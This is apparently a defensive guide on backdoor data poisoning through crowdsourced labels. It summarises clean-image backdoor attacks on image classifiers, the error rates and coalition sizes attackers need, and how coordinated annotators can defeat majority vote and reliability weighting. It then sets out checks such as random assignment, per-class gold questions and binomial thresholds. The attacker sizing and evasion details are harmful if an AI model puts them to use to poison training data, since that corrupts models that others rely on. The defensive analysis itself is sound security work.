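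Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, found FLIP even more sensitive to the model. With 3% of labels wrong and attacks from all nine other classes, FLIP's success rate was 86.3% on a network closely related to the one the attacker had planned for, but 3.4% on a vision transformer. In both sets of experiments, FLIP worked well on closely related networks and poorly on transformers. Keeping the choice of model private makes FLIP less reliable, but it gives a buyer little protection against attackers who use a different kind of trigger.

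### Triggers already present in the images

With FLIP, the attacker starts from a trigger and searches for labels that will teach the model to respond to it. An attacker can also start from a feature that some of the photographs already have, like the clouds in the earlier example.

The experiments in *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* use a feature that nobody would notice, a weighted sum of the pixel values in the bottom-right 3×3 patch. The attacker takes the 5% of CIFAR-10 photographs with the highest sums and labels them all as frogs. The backdoor then works on new photographs that happen to have a high sum and on others whose sum the attacker raises by slightly changing the corner.

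ResNet-20, a small classifier, classified 89.9% of the naturally high-scoring photographs as frogs, but only 48.2% of the altered ones. For a small vision transformer, the rates were 62.7% and 39.1%. When the attacker relabeled 2% of the photographs instead of 5%, most of the altered photographs stopped working. Relabeling 5% of the collection means 2,500 wrong labels, which is more than FLIP needs, but the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the buyer's model.

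It also works best for someone who controls the whole collection. Every photograph that has the feature and keeps its correct label is evidence against the connection the attacker wants the model to learn. An annotator who labels half the photographs leaves about half of this evidence in place.

In multi-label data, where each image has a list of everything it shows, the feature can be an ordinary combination of objects. In *Clean-Image Backdoor*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) used MS-COCO, a large public image collection, and deleted "traffic light" from the lists for street scenes that contained a person, a car and a traffic light. They changed the labels of roughly 1,200 images, or 1.5% of the training set. The trained models still recognised traffic lights elsewhere but missed them when a person and a car were also in the picture. The paper also describes versions in which the model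 reports an object that isn't there or mistakes one object for another.

The success rate on MS-COCO was 89.1% for one type of model and 96.1% for another. On two smaller collections, with "person and car" as the trigger and 5% of the images relabeled, it ranged from 85.0% to 93.8%. These figures count only images that an untampered model had labeled correctly, since untampered models already missed the object in 9% to 37% of the images. Anyone can set off this backdoor with an unedited street photo, as long as it contains the right objects. Shorter combinations of objects work better, because many correctly labeled images contain only some of the objects in a long combination and weaken its effect.

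Xu and colleagues needed the fewest wrong labels, using a feature found by a neural network rather than a person. The network finds a variation that occurs naturally within every class and that a classifier will learn easily. On CIFAR-10, the variations it found were mostly differences in color. The attacker mislabels the photographs in which the variation is strongest, and later uses the same network to add it to new images.

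Mislabeling 45 photographs, or 0.1% of the 45,000 outside the target class, produced an attack success rate of 98.5% and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. With 1% mislabeled, the success rate stayed above 90% on all four types of network that Xu and colleagues tried, including a vision transformer. When they instead picked a feature by hand, mislabeling the darkest 1% of photographs and darkening the test images, the attack success rate was only 42.9%.

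This attack also needs access to much less of the data. With a tenth of the photographs, an attacker reached 90.3%, compared with 20.4% for FLIP in the same test. On CIFAR-100, the rate with a tenth of the data was 68.2%, and mislabeling 0.1% of the images gave only 45.9%, so such a small number of wrong labels does not work as well on every dataset. The attacker also gives up some control, because the trigger is whatever variation the network finds. In these experiments, the attacker had to tell the network the true class of each image before the network could add the trigger.

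500 wrong labels is a reasonable estimate for an attacker who wants a particular faint trigger to work on one class. An attacker who will accept any trigger may need only a tenth as many, so a buyer should not treat 500 as a minimum.

### Where the wrong labels fall

FLIP puts most of its wrong labels in one class, so they make up a much larger share of that class than of the whole dataset. When the attacker wanted trucks classified as deer, Dey and Islam found that 1,297 of the 1,500 wrong labels were on photographs of trucks. The 1,500 wrong labels were 3% of all labels in the dataset, but 26% of the 5,000 trucks were mislabeled. When the attacker wanted dogs classified as cats, 1,416 of the 1,500 were on dogs, or 28% of that class.

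The search covers the whole collection and can assign any wrong class, so the method doesn't force this concentration. Trucks labeled "deer" are usually the most useful. Of the 1,500 wrong labels, 1,209 were "deer", so a buyer who inspected only the photographs with that label would miss the other 291.

The concentration is visible in the trained model's accuracy on individual classes. Xu and colleagues found that FLIP lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on average over the ten classes, but by 13.3 points in the source class, trucks. CIFAR-10's test set has 1,000 trucks, so the model made 133 more mistakes on them. The attack by Chen and colleagues has the same weakness. When Xu and colleagues reran it, accuracy on the affected category was about 20 points lower than with their own attack, while overall accuracy differed by about 2 points. A buyer who tests a model should check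 accuracy for each class, using test labels from someone other than the training data's annotators.

Attacks are harder to notice when they draw on all classes. The mislabeled photographs in *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* came from the nine other classes in almost random proportions, with slightly more trucks than anything else. About 5% of each class was mislabeled, which could pass for carelessness if the buyer looked only at the number of wrong labels. The 45 wrong labels in Xu and colleagues' smallest test average five per class. But all of them assign the same target class, while careless annotators' mistakes are usually spread over many classes.

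### The error rate an attacker must reach

The running example simplifies FLIP's pattern by placing all 500 wrong labels on the 5,000 trucks. At the share Dey and Islam counted, about 430 of the 500 would be on trucks, so the example slightly overstates how concentrated they are.

The finished file contains 4,500 photographs labeled "truck" and 5,500 labeled "deer". A buyer who knew the classes were equal in size would notice the difference at once, but buyers usually commission labels because they do not know how many photographs belong to each class.

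How conspicuous the attacker is depends on how many trucks the 500 wrong labels are spread over. Let *n* be the number of photographs in the source class, *m* the number of wrong labels the backdoor needs, and *a* the share of labels that the attacker controls. If the platform assigns photographs at random, the attacker labels about *a* × *n* photographs from the source class. To place *m* wrong labels among them, the attacker must mislabel them at the rate

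r = m / (a × n)

With *m* = 500 and *n* = 5,000, this gives:

| Share of labels controlled (a) | Trucks in that share | Error rate on trucks (r) | Error rate on all photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5,000 | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 2,500 | 20% | 2% |
| 25% | 1,250 | 40% | 4% |
| 10% | 500 | 100% | 10% |

Below a share of 10%, the attacker does not have enough trucks. In general, the smallest possible share is *m* / *n*.

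The last two columns matter for different checks. An attacker who supplies half of the labels mislabels 2% of all photographs but 20% of trucks, which is four times the careless annotator's 5% error rate.

Splitting the work among several accounts does not change *r*. Ten accounts that each supply 5% of the labels together control half of them, and each still has to mislabel one truck in five. But each account labels fewer trucks, so a buyer who tests accounts separately has less evidence about each one.

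The value *a* is the attacker's share of the source class, which is larger than their share of all labels if they can pick out trucks. When several people label each photograph, *a* is the share of final labels the attacker can decide, which may be much smaller than their share of the answers submitted.

Because *m* is uncertain, the table gives *r* for several values of *m*, assuming a class of 5,000. On ResNet-32, 300 wrong labels were enough for the corner patches, and 1,000 made the wave trigger almost perfect.

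| Wrong labels needed (m) | a = 100% | a = 50% | a = 20% | a = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6% | 12% | 30% | 60% |
| 500 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 40% | 100% | Impossible |

### When the formula misleads

The formula assumes that an attacker can choose which images to mislabel as well from a share of the collection as from all of it, which is false for FLIP. An attacker with a 10% share has to mislabel every truck in it to reach 500, so there is no choice to make, and 500 trucks picked at random gave a success rate of only 7.7%. The reviewer who settles disputes about 710 trucks has little more choice, and would have to mislabel 70% of them to plant a backdoor that would probably be weak.

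For larger shares, the estimate can be corrected using the results on partial knowledge. An attacker with 60% of the collection needs about 1,000 wrong labels rather than 500, so the error rate on trucks is 1,000 / 3,000, or 33%, whereas the formula with *m* = 500 gives 17%. For FLIP, *r* is therefore a lower limit, and an attacker who controls only part of the labels would be easier to catch than *r* implies. Designing checks for the lower limit is still sensible, because the attacker may have seen the other photographs elsewhere, for example in a public dataset.

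The other assumption, a single source class, errs in the opposite direction. An attacker who draws on all nine other classes can use 45,000 photographs. FLIP needed about 1,000 wrong labels for this version of the attack. Spread evenly, they would make up 2.2% of the attacker's labels in each class if the attacker controls all the labels, and 4.4% if the attacker controls half, compared with 20% for the single-class attack.

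The trigger that Xu and colleagues' network finds requires an even lower error rate. If 45 wrong labels are enough, an attacker who labels a tenth of the collection has to mislabel 1% of the photographs outside the target class. Even if working from a tenth of the data required ten times as many wrong labels, the rate would be 10%, about that of a poorly trained annotator. No check based on error rates alone can distinguish an attacker who mislabels 1% of photographs from an honest annotator. A buyer would have to check whether the annotator keeps mislabeling photographs as the same class.

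## Choosing how many people label each item and how to combine their answers

When several people label each photograph, a false answer changes the final label only if it wins the vote. The share of final labels an attacker can decide, *a*, therefore depends on the number of answers per photograph, who labels which photograph and the rule for combining the answers.

### How many answers buyers order

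Three answers per item is a common choice. It is the default in Amazon's Ground Truth for classifying text and for marking which pixels belong to an object, according to Amazon Web Services. The default for drawing boxes around objects is five. CIFAR-10N, a relabeled version of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs, also has three answers per photograph. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has 747 annotators.

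Some professional platforms collect more answers per item. Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025), in *Minority Reports*, studied one that gathered five to twelve answers to each question about people in street photographs, depending on how ambiguous the question was. It gathered about eleven per question on a second set of street photographs.

### How many trucks a coalition can decide

Suppose the platform assigns photographs at random and a coalition supplies a share *c* of all answers. With three answers per photograph, the coalition decides the label if it supplies two or three of them. The chance of exactly two is 3 × c² × (1 − c), and the chance of all three is c³. If the coalition's share is 10%, its chance of deciding a label is 0.027 + 0.001, or 2.8%.

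For any odd number of answers *k*, the calculation adds up the chances of every possible majority:

a = sum of C(k, j) × c^j × (1 − c)^(k − j), for j from (k + 1)/2 to k

Here C(k, j) is the number of ways to pick *j* answers out of *k*. The table gives the result in percent, with the number of trucks out of 5,000 in parentheses. It assumes for now that honest annotators never make mistakes.

| Coalition share | 1 answer | 3 answers | 5 answers | 7 answers |
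|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 (250) | 0.7 (36) | 0.12 (6) | 0.02 (1) |
| 10% | 10 (500) | 2.8 (140) | 0.86 (43) | 0.27 (14) |
| 20% | 20 (1,000) | 10.4 (520) | 5.8 (290) | 3.3 (167) |
| 30% | 30 (1,500) | 21.6 (1,080) | 16.3 (815) | 12.6 (630) |

If one person labels each photograph, a coalition of 10% of the annotators can place the 500 wrong labels of the running example. If three people label each photograph and the majority answer is used, the coalition can place about 140. In the FLIP experiments with the wave trigger, 500 wrong labels gave an attack success rate of 87.2% and 150 gave 12.4%. These rates are an upper bound for the coalition, because it cannot choose the most useful photographs and can only mislabel the trucks on which it happens to hold a majority.

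To decide the labels of 500 trucks, a coalition needs to control 10% of the answers when each photograph gets one answer, 19.6% when it gets three, 24.7% when it gets five and 27.9% when it gets seven. Going from one answer to three nearly doubles the share the coalition needs, but going from three to seven adds only about eight percentage points and raises the number of answers the buyer pays for from 150,000 to 350,000.

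Redundancy also makes an attack inefficient, because the first coalition member to see a truck usually cannot know whether a second member will get the same one. If all members of a 10% coalition label every truck they see as a deer, they give 1,500 false answers to change 140 labels, and each member is wrong on every truck they see.

The protection is weaker against attacks that need fewer labels. The smallest attack by Xu and colleagues needed only 45 wrong labels, spread over nine classes. Even with seven answers per photograph, a coalition of 10% of the annotators decides the labels of about 123 of the 45,000 photographs outside the target class. Collecting more answers also lets the coalition see more of the photographs, which helps its members plan which ones to mislabel. They see 10% of the photographs with one answer each, 27% with three and 52% with seven.

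The formula treats a coalition as many separate accounts. A platform normally lets an account label each photograph only once, so a person with one account cannot supply two of three votes, even if that account does a quarter of the work, but someone who has bought or rented several accounts can. A buyer of labels who groups accounts by payment destination or device can ask the platform never to give the same photograph to two accounts in one group. This rule stops the group from forming a majority by itself, whatever its share of the work.

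### Honest mistakes add to the coalition's votes

A coalition doesn't always need a majority to win a vote. Suppose one of its members labels a photograph of a dog "cat", and two honest annotators each independently make the same mistake 10% of the time. At least one of them will make it on 19% of such photographs (1 − 0.9²), giving "cat" at least two of the three votes.

If honest annotators call a dog "cat" at rate *e*, any single answer is "cat" with probability c + (1 − c) × e. Using this probability in place of *c* in the formula accounts for these mistakes. The table does this for 5,000 dogs, with three answers each and a 10% coalition that calls every dog a cat.

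| Honest annotators who make the same mistake | Dogs labeled "cat" without a coalition | With a 10% coalition |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 140 |
| 2% | 6 | 192 |
| 5% | 36 | 285 |
| 10% | 140 | 473 |

If honest annotators make mistakes 10% of the time, the coalition adds about 330 wrong labels instead of 140. An attacker therefore gains by choosing two classes that people already confuse. Few people mistake a truck for a deer, so the running example is a relatively hard case for the attacker. But the extra labels fall on photographs that honest annotators found confusing, which may not be the ones the attacker wants.

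Honest error rates can be higher than the 5% assumed for the careless annotator. Wullschleger and colleagues found that in CIFAR-10N, the average annotator was right on 82% of photographs and the majority vote on 91.2%. The majority vote therefore leaves about 4,400 wrong labels in 50,000 without any known attack, so another 500 would not stand out in the total. Collecting more answers per photograph reduces these errors. In a separate collection of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs with about 51 answers each, the majority vote was right on 99.2%, though the annotators were also more accurate, at 95% on average.

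Honest mistakes are not independent either, because some images mislead almost everyone. When Liao and colleagues tried to predict which annotators would disagree with the majority, knowing the image helped more than knowing the annotator. Extra answers help less on such images than the formula suggests, and clearer instructions about similar classes may help more than a fourth or fifth annotator.

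### What happens when annotators choose their photographs

All of these figures depend on random assignment, which some platforms do not provide. In a support forum post, *Ensuring Equal Distribution of Tasks Among Workers in AWS Ground Truth*, a buyer who used Ground Truth with a private team reported that tasks went to whoever asked first. With one answer per image, a single fast worker could have labeled every image.

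If coalition members can gather on the same photographs, they need very few answers. In a job with three answers per photograph, two votes on each of 500 trucks come to 1,000 of the 150,000 answers, or 0.67%, compared with the 19.6% the coalition needed under random assignment. Collecting seven answers per photograph does not fix this, because four votes on each truck come to 2,000 of the 350,000 answers, an even smaller share (0.57%). Before paying for more answers, a buyer should therefore make sure that the platform picks the annotators for each photograph at random, and should count how often annotators skip a photograph.

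Coordinated attackers who choose which items to label can influence the combined answers even if they never have a majority. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing*, added simulated workers who coordinated both their choice of items and their answers to four real collections of crowdsourced answers. Three collections were about texts, and one was about whether two product listings matched. The attackers did not know which aggregation rule the buyer used, so they planned their attack against a different one. The attackers concentrated on items where honest workers already disagreed.

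In the main comparison of aggregation rules, five colluding workers each labeled half of the items. The attack's success rate is the share of previously correct labels that became wrong, averaged over eight aggregation rules.

| Collection | Honest answers per item | Coalition share of all answers | Labels overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events in a text | 10 | about 20% | 26% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 10 | about 20% | 41% |
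| Sentiment of company reviews | 20 | about 11% | 11% |
| Matching product listings | 3 | about 45% | 55% |

In the first three collections, five malicious votes could not outnumber the honest ones. If the honest workers had made no mistakes and the platform had assigned items at random, a 20% coalition would, by the formula, control less than 1% of the items in the first two collections. Most of the difference arises because honest workers disagree with each other and the coalition is free to exploit that.

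The attackers could also see the honest workers' answers, which annotators normally cannot. When Chen and colleagues limited this view to 30% of the items, the attack's success rate was still 5.7 times that of the best earlier method on average. A buyer should ensure that annotators cannot see each other's answers or a running vote count. Reviewers and team leads may need to see this information, which is another reason to limit what any one reviewer or lead can change.

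### Cancelling answers and adding them

Paying several people to label each item is expensive, so platforms look for answers they can skip. Liao and colleagues designed a method that predicts whether a person will disagree with the eventual majority on a given question. If the risk is high, the platform cancels the assignment before the person does the work, but only after at least three earlier answers have come in and few of them dissent. In a simulation on about a million answers from 94 annotators, the method removed over 35% of the answers and kept more than 99.9% of the majority labels.

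Those results measure how well the method preserves the existing majority, and the simulation included no planned attack. How much cancelling answers helps a coalition depends on how many the buyer had ordered. With five, three that agree have already settled the vote, so cancelling the other two changes nothing. With eleven, a 10% coalition under random assignment would decide the labels of only one or two of 5,000 trucks, but about 14 if cancellations left seven answers per truck.

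Which answers the method cancels may matter more than how many. An honest annotator who calls a truck "truck" after three coalition members have called it "deer" is in the minority. If this happens often, the method will rate that annotator as likely to disagree and cancel more of their work, including answers that could have corrected the label or revealed the attack. A buyer who uses such a method could exempt a random sample of photographs to check whether cancellation changes the labels.

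The platform can get the protection of five answers without collecting all five for every photograph. It first collects three and accepts the label if they all agree. Otherwise it sends the photograph to two more annotators, chosen at random, and takes the majority of five. A coalition gets its label accepted on exactly the same photographs as it would if all five had answered from the start, because three matching answers are already a majority of five. If honest annotators err on 5% of photographs, about 14% will need the extra answers, so the job takes about 164,000 answers instead of 250,000. This method also avoids giving one reviewer the final word on every dispute, although someone must still decide the few photographs on which no answer gets three votes.

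### How the Dawid-Skene model weighs answers

When annotators choose among several classes, Ground Truth by default combines their answers with expectation-maximization rather than a plain majority vote, according to AWS's *Annotation consolidation function creation*. This procedure of repeated guesses and updates is also used to fit the Dawid-Skene model.

In a small example of the procedure, five annotators label eight photographs as truck (T) or deer (D). Ann and Ben make no mistakes, while Cleo, Dan and Eva are careless.

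| Photograph | Ann | Ben | Cleo | Dan | Eva | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, truck | T | T | D | T | T | T |
| 2, truck | T | T | T | D | T | T |
| 3, truck | T | T | T | T | D | T |
| 4, truck | T | T | D | D | D | D |
| 5, deer | D | D | T | D | D | D |
| 6, deer | D | D | D | T | D | D |
| 7, deer | D | D | D | D | T | D |
| 8, deer | D | D | D | D | D | D |

The buyer cannot see which labels are true, so the procedure begins with the majority vote, which is wrong about photograph 4.

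1. **Estimate each annotator's table.** Ann called all three supposed trucks "truck". To avoid estimates of exactly 0% or 100%, the calculation adds one imaginary answer of each kind, which gives her 4/5, or 80%. She also called one of the five supposed deer "truck", which gives 2/7, or 29%. Ben's results are the same. Cleo, Dan and Eva each called two of three supposed trucks "truck" (60%) and four of five supposed deer "deer" (71%).
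2. **Reconsider each photograph.** If photograph 4 shows a truck, the chance of these five answers is 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.40, or 0.041. If it shows a deer, the chance is 0.29 × 0.29 × 0.71 × 0.71 × 0.71, or 0.030. With both classes equally common, the photograph shows a truck with probability 0.041 / (0.041 + 0.030), or 58%.
3. **Repeat.** With photograph 4 now counted as a truck, Ann and Ben have perfect records and the other three look worse. The same calculation gives a 91% chance of a truck.

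Two careful annotators have thus outvoted three careless ones. (The full model also estimates how common each class is, and carries the probabilities from one round to the next instead of settling on one label.)

Now suppose that Cleo, Dan and Eva work together. They label everything correctly except photographs 3 and 4, which they all call deer. The majority vote accepts both wrong labels. In the first round of estimates, the three attackers have perfect records, while Ann and Ben seem to have mistaken two deer for trucks. The calculation then gives a 91% chance that photograph 3 shows a deer, so weighting makes the wrong label look more certain than the three-to-two vote did.

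The model goes wrong here because it assumes that annotators' errors are independent. Three independent people would seldom make the same mistake on the same two photographs, so the model counts agreement among three annotators as strong evidence, even when they have coordinated their answers.

### Models that allow for difficult items

The Dawid-Skene model gives an annotator the same chance of error on every truck, whether the photograph is clear or blurred. Item response models, which come from the study of school and aptitude tests, also estimate how difficult each item is. In the simplest version, the probability of a correct answer is

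1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

An annotator with ability 2 is right 88% of the time on an item of difficulty 0 and 50% of the time on an item of difficulty 2. More elaborate versions also account for lucky guesses and for how sharply an item separates strong annotators from weak ones. Wullschleger and colleagues also combined these models with a table of each annotator's typical confusions, as in Dawid-Skene.

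Estimating difficulty is fairer to honest annotators, who lose less credit for mislabeling a blurred photograph. It may also help attackers. If a coalition concentrates its false answers on certain trucks, the model can attribute the disagreement to the difficulty of those photographs. A buyer should check the photographs rated hardest, because a clear picture of a truck should not be among them.

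### When weighting helps

Weighting answers by annotator reliability helps most when annotators differ greatly in reliability and each has labeled enough items for it to be estimated. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, simulated twelve annotators answering yes-or-no questions about products. Five were experts, five were mediocre and two were "adversarial", each answering 35% to 50% of questions correctly. The Dawid-Skene model, which weights answers by estimated reliability, was six to seven percentage points more accurate than majority vote, whether each item had three, five or seven answers.

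A simpler weighting rule did much worse. It raised an annotator's weight, up to a maximum of 2, after each agreement with the group and lowered it after each disagreement. With three answers per item, it did no better than majority vote, and even the adversarial annotators ended with a median weight of 1.9. Each annotator's own vote was a third of the group result used to judge them, and that result was wrong on a fifth of the items. With seven answers, the adversarial annotators' median weight fell to 0.4, but the rule still beat majority vote by only about two points. A buyer whose platform uses trust scores should ask whether the scores come from agreement with other annotators or from questions with known answers.

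The two adversarial annotators in this simulation answered independently and were little less accurate than a coin toss. Wullschleger and colleagues ran a similar test on a dataset of lookalike animals, replacing the answers of up to half the annotators with random ones. All the methods coped with a few random annotators. Dawid-Skene did better than the item response models when there were few, but worse when there were many. These experiments show that weighting can deal with spam, but they are a poor test of how it handles a coalition, because random answers rarely agree on one wrong class.

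On real answers without planted attackers, Dawid-Skene does not always beat majority vote. For the lookalike animals, it raised the score for correct labels from 81.2% to 84.3%. For CIFAR-10N, the real collection closest to the running example, the score fell from 91.2% to 90.8%. One likely reason is that Dawid-Skene estimates a ten-by-ten table of classes for each annotator, and the average annotator labeled only about 200 photographs, or 20 per class. The best item response model reached 91.5%, only 0.3 points above the simpler majority vote.

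*The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2026) derives the conditions under which no other rule can beat majority vote for yes-or-no questions and equally accurate annotators. If both kinds of mistake are equally common, majority vote is the best possible rule as long as the error rate is lower than the rarer answer's share of the items. For the question "Is this a truck?", where the answer is yes for 10% of photographs, that means an error rate below 10%. The proof requires annotators who are better than chance and not adversarial, so it is not evidence that majority vote will withstand a coalition.

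### Attackers who earn a high weight

Any rule that rewards agreement also gives attackers a reason to agree most of the time. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) tested this on numeric ratings, such as the strength of an emotion in a text on a scale from −100 to 100. The paper attacked two methods that average the ratings and give more weight to people who are usually close to the average. One method divides everyone's total squared distance from the averages by a person's own, and the natural logarithm of the result is that person's weight. Someone who contributes a tenth of the total gets a weight of 2.3, and someone who contributes a hundredth gets 4.6.

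The simulated attackers coordinated their ratings and, in the strongest version, knew every honest rating. They stayed within the range of the honest ratings and gave up on texts where they had little chance of changing the result, so they received higher weights than the honest workers. On the emotion ratings, adding one malicious rating to the ten honest ones for each attacked text raised the average squared error to 93.69, equivalent to a shift of about 9.7 points. Attackers who gave random ratings or always chose the highest honest value did less damage.

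Fang and colleagues also tested two defenses:

- **Median of weighted averages.** For each item, the buyer sorts the ratings from lowest to highest, divides them into groups, calculates a weighted average within each group and takes the median of those averages. A few extreme ratings then affect only the groups at the ends.
- **Removing the most influential workers.** The buyer measures how much the results change when each worker is left out, and removes those whose absence changes them most.

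Taking the median and removing workers both reduced the damage, and removing workers did better. But the researchers gave that defense an advantage by supplying the number of attackers, which a real buyer would not know. The median still let through considerable error when there were many attackers. On temperature forecasts with 30% malicious workers, its mean squared error was 14.57, the square of about 3.8 degrees.

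The median needs answers that can be put in order, so it suits ratings better than classes such as truck and deer. For either kind of answer, a buyer can measure influence by leaving out one account, or a group of accounts that share a payment destination, then recomputing the labels and counting how many change, for example from "deer" to "truck". Leaving out an honest annotator should change few labels, and the changes should not all be in the same direction. Testing groups matters because leaving out one account at a time may miss a coalition whose other members still win the vote.

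### When most of the answers are dishonest

If a coalition supplies most of the answers, no calculation on the answers alone can identify the honest side. For example, in the simpler item response models for yes-or-no questions, you can reverse every inferred label and change the sign of every annotator's ability and every item's difficulty without changing how well the model fits the answers. The same answers therefore fit both a version in which most annotators are reliable and a few are usually wrong, and a version in which the few are right. Wullschleger and colleagues choose between the two by starting from the majority vote, and note that this is likely to select the wrong version if more than half of the labels are wrong.

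A coalition that is small overall can still create this problem if its members can choose which photographs they label, because they can then form a majority on trucks. The Dawid-Skene model estimates annotators' accuracy on trucks separately, so the coalition's honest work on the other nine classes will not correct the estimate.

The buyer needs information from outside the crowd to break the tie. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, proved that a modest amount can be enough. Workers rate the quality of items, but the reliable workers may be a minority, and the others can coordinate in any way they like. The buyer personally checks a small random selection of items, and can then use the combined ratings to pick out nearly all the good items with only a small share of bad ones. The number of items to check does not grow with the size of the collection.

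However, the number of checks grows roughly with the inverse square of the share of bad items the buyer tolerates, so lowering that share from 10% to 1% requires about a hundred times as many. In the running example, even 1% is too lenient, because 500 wrong labels in 50,000 are exactly 1%. A buyer who wants to rule out a backdoor this way has to check many more items than one who only wants a mostly correct collection, and those items have to include enough trucks.

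## Writing gold questions and setting the pass mark

Gold questions work well against spammers and careless annotators, who get many of them wrong. An annotator who mislabels only trucks is harder to catch, because most gold questions show something else.

### Common settings

Most jobs use gold questions both in an entry quiz and during ordinary work, and the pass mark usually applies to both stages.

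Appen's platform was once called CrowdFlower and later Figure Eight. Under its older default, described in Appen's *Test Question Enabling and Quiz Mode*, each page of up to 19 items included one gold question, so on a page of ten photographs, one was a test. Buyers chose their own pass mark. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) required its CrowdFlower workers to score at least 70% on the quiz.

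Newer guidance comes from Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* and the manuals of two labeling tools, CVAT's *Automated QA, Review & Honeypots* and Potato's *Quality Control Features*. Khan's *How Do You Grade the Graders?* describes a system for three annotators who transcribe and translate calls to a health hotline in Mozambique.

| System | Gold questions | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Figure Eight's older default, ten items per page | One in ten | 70% in the 2018 study |
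| Appen | 50 to 100 per job | Set by the buyer |
| CVAT | 5% to 15% of the collection | Set by the buyer, separately for each class if needed |
| Potato's sample settings | One in 20 | 70%, judged after ten questions |
| Khan's health hotline | Three in 30 | 85% or 90%, depending on the task |

So gold questions still take up roughly a tenth of the work or less. *CDAS* (2012) offers some support for that share. In its tests on Mechanical Turk, estimates of workers' accuracy stopped changing much once more than 10% of the items were gold questions. In the same tests, a worker's approval rating on the platform was a poor guide to their accuracy on a particular job.

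Some labeling tools also require a minimum number of answers before an annotator can fail. In Label Studio, an annotator who gets every gold question wrong can continue until they reach that minimum, according to HumanSignal's *Project settings*. This protects honest annotators from losing their work over one early mistake.

The entry quiz often removes far more people than the later gold questions. In *Microtask crowdsourcing for disease mention annotation in PubMed abstracts* (2014), 346 people took the quiz, and 145 passed and went on to annotate at least one abstract. The later gold questions removed only one of them. An attacker who plans ahead can answer the quiz honestly, so the later questions matter more for security.

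### What makes a good gold question

Appen advises buyers to choose gold questions that look like the rest of the collection and follow the written instructions. The questions should be hard enough to test an annotator but easy enough for anyone who follows the instructions. If two answers are defensible, the buyer should accept both. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) adds that a quiz should cover the different kinds of question in the job.

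To catch an attacker who plans which labels to change, the buyer should also draw the gold questions at random from the collection being labeled. FLIP's attackers choose particular photographs to mislabel, so they would honestly label truck photographs from anywhere else. Gold questions that use only very clear photographs could also miss the attack if the attacker tends to choose unusual ones. Scale AI tells buyers to add harder questions if annotators score around 90% on the gold questions but audits of their ordinary work give different results.

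Gold questions can also train annotators. After a mistake, Appen can show the right answer and the reason for it, which helps honest annotators but also reveals which item was a test. A buyer can avoid this conflict by keeping two sets of questions, a quiz set with explanations and a set without them for ordinary work. Appen lets the buyer assign each question to either stage.

### What the pass mark measures

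On a ten-question quiz with a pass mark of 70%, a spammer who guesses at random has less than one chance in 100,000 of passing if there are ten classes to choose from. With yes-or-no questions, the chance is 17%, so those jobs need a longer quiz.

In the running example, the attacker who controls half the labels mislabels 20% of trucks, which is 2% of all photographs. If the attacker makes no other mistakes, their expected score is about 98%, while the careless annotator's is 95%. Even someone who mislabels every truck scores 90% when a tenth of the questions show trucks, and passes at every mark in the table.

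Raising the pass mark mostly removes honest annotators. Suppose the buyer asks 50 questions, five of them about trucks, and requires a score of 96%, which allows two mistakes. The honest but careless annotator would fail 46% of the time, and the attacker would fail 6% of the time.

Scoring truck questions separately doesn't help much if there are only five of them. An attacker who mislabels 20% of trucks has a 0.8⁵, or 33%, chance of getting all five right. With 30 truck questions, that chance falls to 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%.

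However, a single miss proves little, because an honest annotator who errs on 5% of trucks will miss at least one of 30 questions 79% of the time. So the buyer needs to know how many misses are too many.

### Setting a threshold for each class

A binomial test answers this by calculating how often an honest annotator would do at least as badly by chance. If the honest error rate is *p* and the annotator answers *n* questions, the chance of *k* or more misses is

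P = sum of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), for j from k to n

An honest annotator with a 5% error rate misses five or more of 30 truck questions 1.6% of the time. An attacker who mislabels 20% of trucks misses that many 74% of the time. A threshold of five would therefore be reasonable for testing one person on one class.

A buyer who tests 100 annotators on ten classes runs 1,000 tests. If each test has a 1.6% chance of flagging an honest annotator, about 16 would do so. To keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, the buyer can divide 5% by the number of tests, which allows 0.005% for each. The threshold then rises to nine misses, which the attacker reaches only 13% of the time.

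Counting each wrong answer separately works better. Honest annotators who misread a truck usually choose a similar class, such as car, while the attacker always chooses "deer". If a 5% error rate were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each would get about 0.6%, so 1% is a cautious estimate of how often honest people label a truck "deer". Ten classes have 90 pairs of a true class and a wrong answer, which makes 9,000 tests for 100 annotators. Each test therefore needs a much stricter limit, but the threshold for 30 questions is still only six misses, and the attacker reaches it 57% of the time.

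The table gives the chance of reaching the threshold for different numbers of truck questions, assuming one answer per photograph and one account.

| Attacker's share of labels | Trucks labeled "deer" | 5 truck questions (threshold 4) | 30 (threshold 6) | 60 (threshold 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | Under 0.1% | 7% | 39% |
| 50% | 20% | 0.7% | 57% | 97% |
| 20% | 50% | 19% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
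| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Sixty questions for each of ten classes comes to 600, or 1.2% of the collection. The buyer doesn't need separate questions for all 90 pairs of true class and wrong label, because each photograph of a truck tests for all nine wrong labels.

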